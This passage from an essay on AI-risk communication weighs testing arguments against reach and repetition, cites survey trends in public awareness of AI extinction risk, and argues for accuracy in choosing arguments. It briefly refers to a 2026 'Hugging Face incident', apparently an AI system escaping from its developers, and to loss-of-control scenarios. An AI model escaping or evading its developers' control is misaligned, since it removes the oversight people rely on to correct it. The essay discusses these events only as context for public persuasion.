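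For a campaign with a budget of $1 million, then, some testing is almost certainly worthwhile. Similarly, in simulations based on Swayable's results, US Senate campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million would win the most votes by spending about 10 to 13% on producing and testing advertisements. If all the advertisements were almost equally effective, the best amount would be zero.

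Someone sending an article to a sceptical friend has too small an audience to justify testing different arguments. It makes sense to spend a few minutes thinking about what that friend doubts, but not a week comparing essays.

### The case for reach and repetition

Campaigners who care mainly about reach have a strong case. Even a perfect test of ten texts could gain only 3.1 points if the true standard deviation was 2. Doubling the number of readers adds 6.8 points for every original reader, more than twice as much. A newspaper might also have a thousand times as many readers as a blog, whereas no serious argument is a thousand times as persuasive as another.

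Increasing reach also doesn't require predicting what will persuade people. If experienced campaigners can't tell in advance which advertisement will work, people who spend months arguing about the right message may gain nothing from it, when they could have published several decent texts in that time. Some of those texts would reach people that a single text would miss, and seeing how well each one did with readers would provide information too.

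Repetition might be just as valuable. If half of an effect fades, a second text can restore some of it. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one additional advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. They note that small effects could add up to a large one if each new advertisement worked nearly as well as the last. In their data, advertisements changed opinions of candidates about as much in battleground states as elsewhere, even though people in battleground states see far more of them.

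The evidence on voting is less encouraging. The estimated effect on voting intentions was 1.7 points lower in battleground states than elsewhere. The standard error is 1 point, so this gap could be due to chance. But it is large compared with the average effect of 0.7 points, and it is what one would expect if advertisements become less effective when repeated.

Reaching a very large number of people can achieve very little. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment in which people saw political advertisements more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. They add that such effects usually fade quickly. Glimpsing an advertisement is much less exposure than reading an article, so the share of people who finish an article matters as much as the number it reaches.

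Repeating a message can backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes research in which repeating a climate message increased support for action among people who were well disposed towards scientific authority, but reduced it among those who were not. Sentience Institute, a research organisation, also cautions that attitudes are hard to change even with repeated, well-designed messages.

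The case for reaching more people still holds. A writer who is offered space in a national newspaper should accept it, even if a different argument would suit its readers slightly better. But the case is much stronger for finding new readers than for repeating the same text to people who have already rejected it.

### How many people are still new to the topic

Reaching more people is most valuable if many have not yet encountered the idea. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans its open-ended question about causes of extinction five times.

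| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Latest survey, 2026 | 34% |

Before rounding, the first two figures were 6.9% and 12.3%. The second is 178% of the first, so awareness rose by 78%, not 178%.

The latest rise is unlikely to be a sampling accident. With 300 people in each of the last two surveys, chance alone would produce a 10-point gap less than 1% of the time. The share also rose more in under a year than it had in the previous 20 months. But all the participants came from Prolific, so, as the Observatory acknowledges, the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

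One reader of Otto's post about the 24% figure thought that raising awareness was nearly finished. Otto was less satisfied because he thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely.

Two thirds is a rough upper limit on the share of people who are new to the topic, which the surveys don't measure directly. The true share could be much lower, because the 66% who left AI off their lists include people who know the arguments well but rank other dangers higher. The limit is rough because some of the 34% who named AI may have done so because of a film and never read an argument.

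The surveys also allow a rough estimate of how much the average effect of a text would have shrunk if novelty causes much of it. The hypothetical reader described earlier raises their estimate by 4.8 points after a first text and by 1.3 after a second. If readers respond this way and everyone who names AI has already read something, the average effect would have been about 4.6 points in December 2022 and would now be about 3.6.

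Similarly, the advertisements had smaller effects in the 2020 presidential race than in elections below presidential level, where voters usually know less about the candidates. Their effects also differed less from one another in the presidential race. As the public learns about AI, the effects of all the arguments may shrink together, so the choice of argument may not become more important.

### What the news of 2026 may have changed

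The Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents caused the latest rise in awareness. If so, news reports have already given many people their first exposure, and a campaign that repeats the basic warning will add less. An experiment would also find a smaller effect, because people in the comparison group would already be more worried than before.

But the news could make some texts more effective. Readers of a 2023 article had to imagine an AI system escaping from its developers, whereas a new article can describe the Hugging Face incident, which might affect even people who already knew the general argument.

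The increase in awareness may also fade. People answered the latest survey after months of coverage, and AI may drop off their lists once newspapers cover it less. Another survey in a month with little AI news would show how much of the rise was due to recent coverage.

For now, the incidents probably justify updating old texts more than spending more time ranking old arguments. They also make older experiments a less reliable guide. Every study of AI risk described so far that compared several arguments for catastrophe took place before the summer of 2026, at a time when readers had less reason to believe that such things could happen.

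### Reasons to choose carefully even if concern rises equally

The calculations so far treat a higher rating as the only aim. A writer may have other reasons to prefer one argument to another.

Accuracy is the most obvious reason to choose arguments carefully. If a bad argument raises concern as much as a good one, a writer has more reason to be careful, because readers' reactions will not reveal the mistake. A campaign that chose arguments only by test results could spread a false claim because it was frightening. Readers who are more worried for a bad reason have not learned anything about AI, even if the danger is real.

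Arguments also affect what readers think should be done. Someone convinced by "catastrophic tools" may want companies to stop the public from using AI to design weapons. That would do little about "loss of control via speed", in which companies cannot keep up with their own systems. Two readers could therefore both rate their concern at 8 out of 10 and support quite different laws. A policymaker who understands the argument, rather than remembering only the warning, can also judge whether a new proposal addresses it without relying on someone else.

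Good arguments may remain more persuasive than weak ones after readers see objections. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments beside its arguments, most of the people who changed their estimates lowered them. Readers of a one-sided article will probably encounter such objections later, so its initial effect may be misleading. O'Keefe and Hoeken found no average difference in persuasiveness between one-sided and two-sided messages, but messages that raised objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive. A writer can therefore include the main objections with little or no loss of persuasiveness if the text answers them.

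Leaving out weak arguments may also help. *The paradox of argument strength* reports four experiments on political and health topics, including railway construction and full-body health checks, in which adding clearly weak arguments reduced the effect of a strong one. People seemed to average the strength of the arguments instead of adding it up, so a weak argument lowered their overall impression.

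If the same is true of AI risk, an essay that lists ten arguments could persuade fewer people than one that gives only the best two. Writers may also be able to identify weak arguments without testing them, as Grace and Young seem to have done. Removing a weak argument takes very little effort, so it could be worthwhile even when searching for the best one is not.

An argument might persuade the public but damage a campaign's reputation among the researchers whom journalists and officials consult. Field's respondents, for example, mocked the practice of extending trends in computing to predict AGI. One expert who calls a claim nonsense on television could undo the effect of many leaflets. Writers could reduce this risk by asking a few sceptical researchers to read a draft, which costs much less than a large survey.

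Finally, a campaign may need people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, institutions and powerful interests mostly decide policy. They expect this to favour rapid AI development in the United States, where technology companies lobby heavily and new political funding groups aim to elect legislators who oppose regulation. If they are right, a small rise in average concern could leave policy unchanged, especially since few voters name AI among their top issues.

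O'Keefe and Hoeken found that messages were more persuasive when they presented the recommended action as effective (an average correlation of 0.20) and as something the reader could do (also 0.20). These were among the larger differences in their results. Most of the texts in the AI risk experiments explained the danger without asking readers to do anything about it. A writer could add a specific request to almost any argument, such as that readers ask their representative to support a particular bill.
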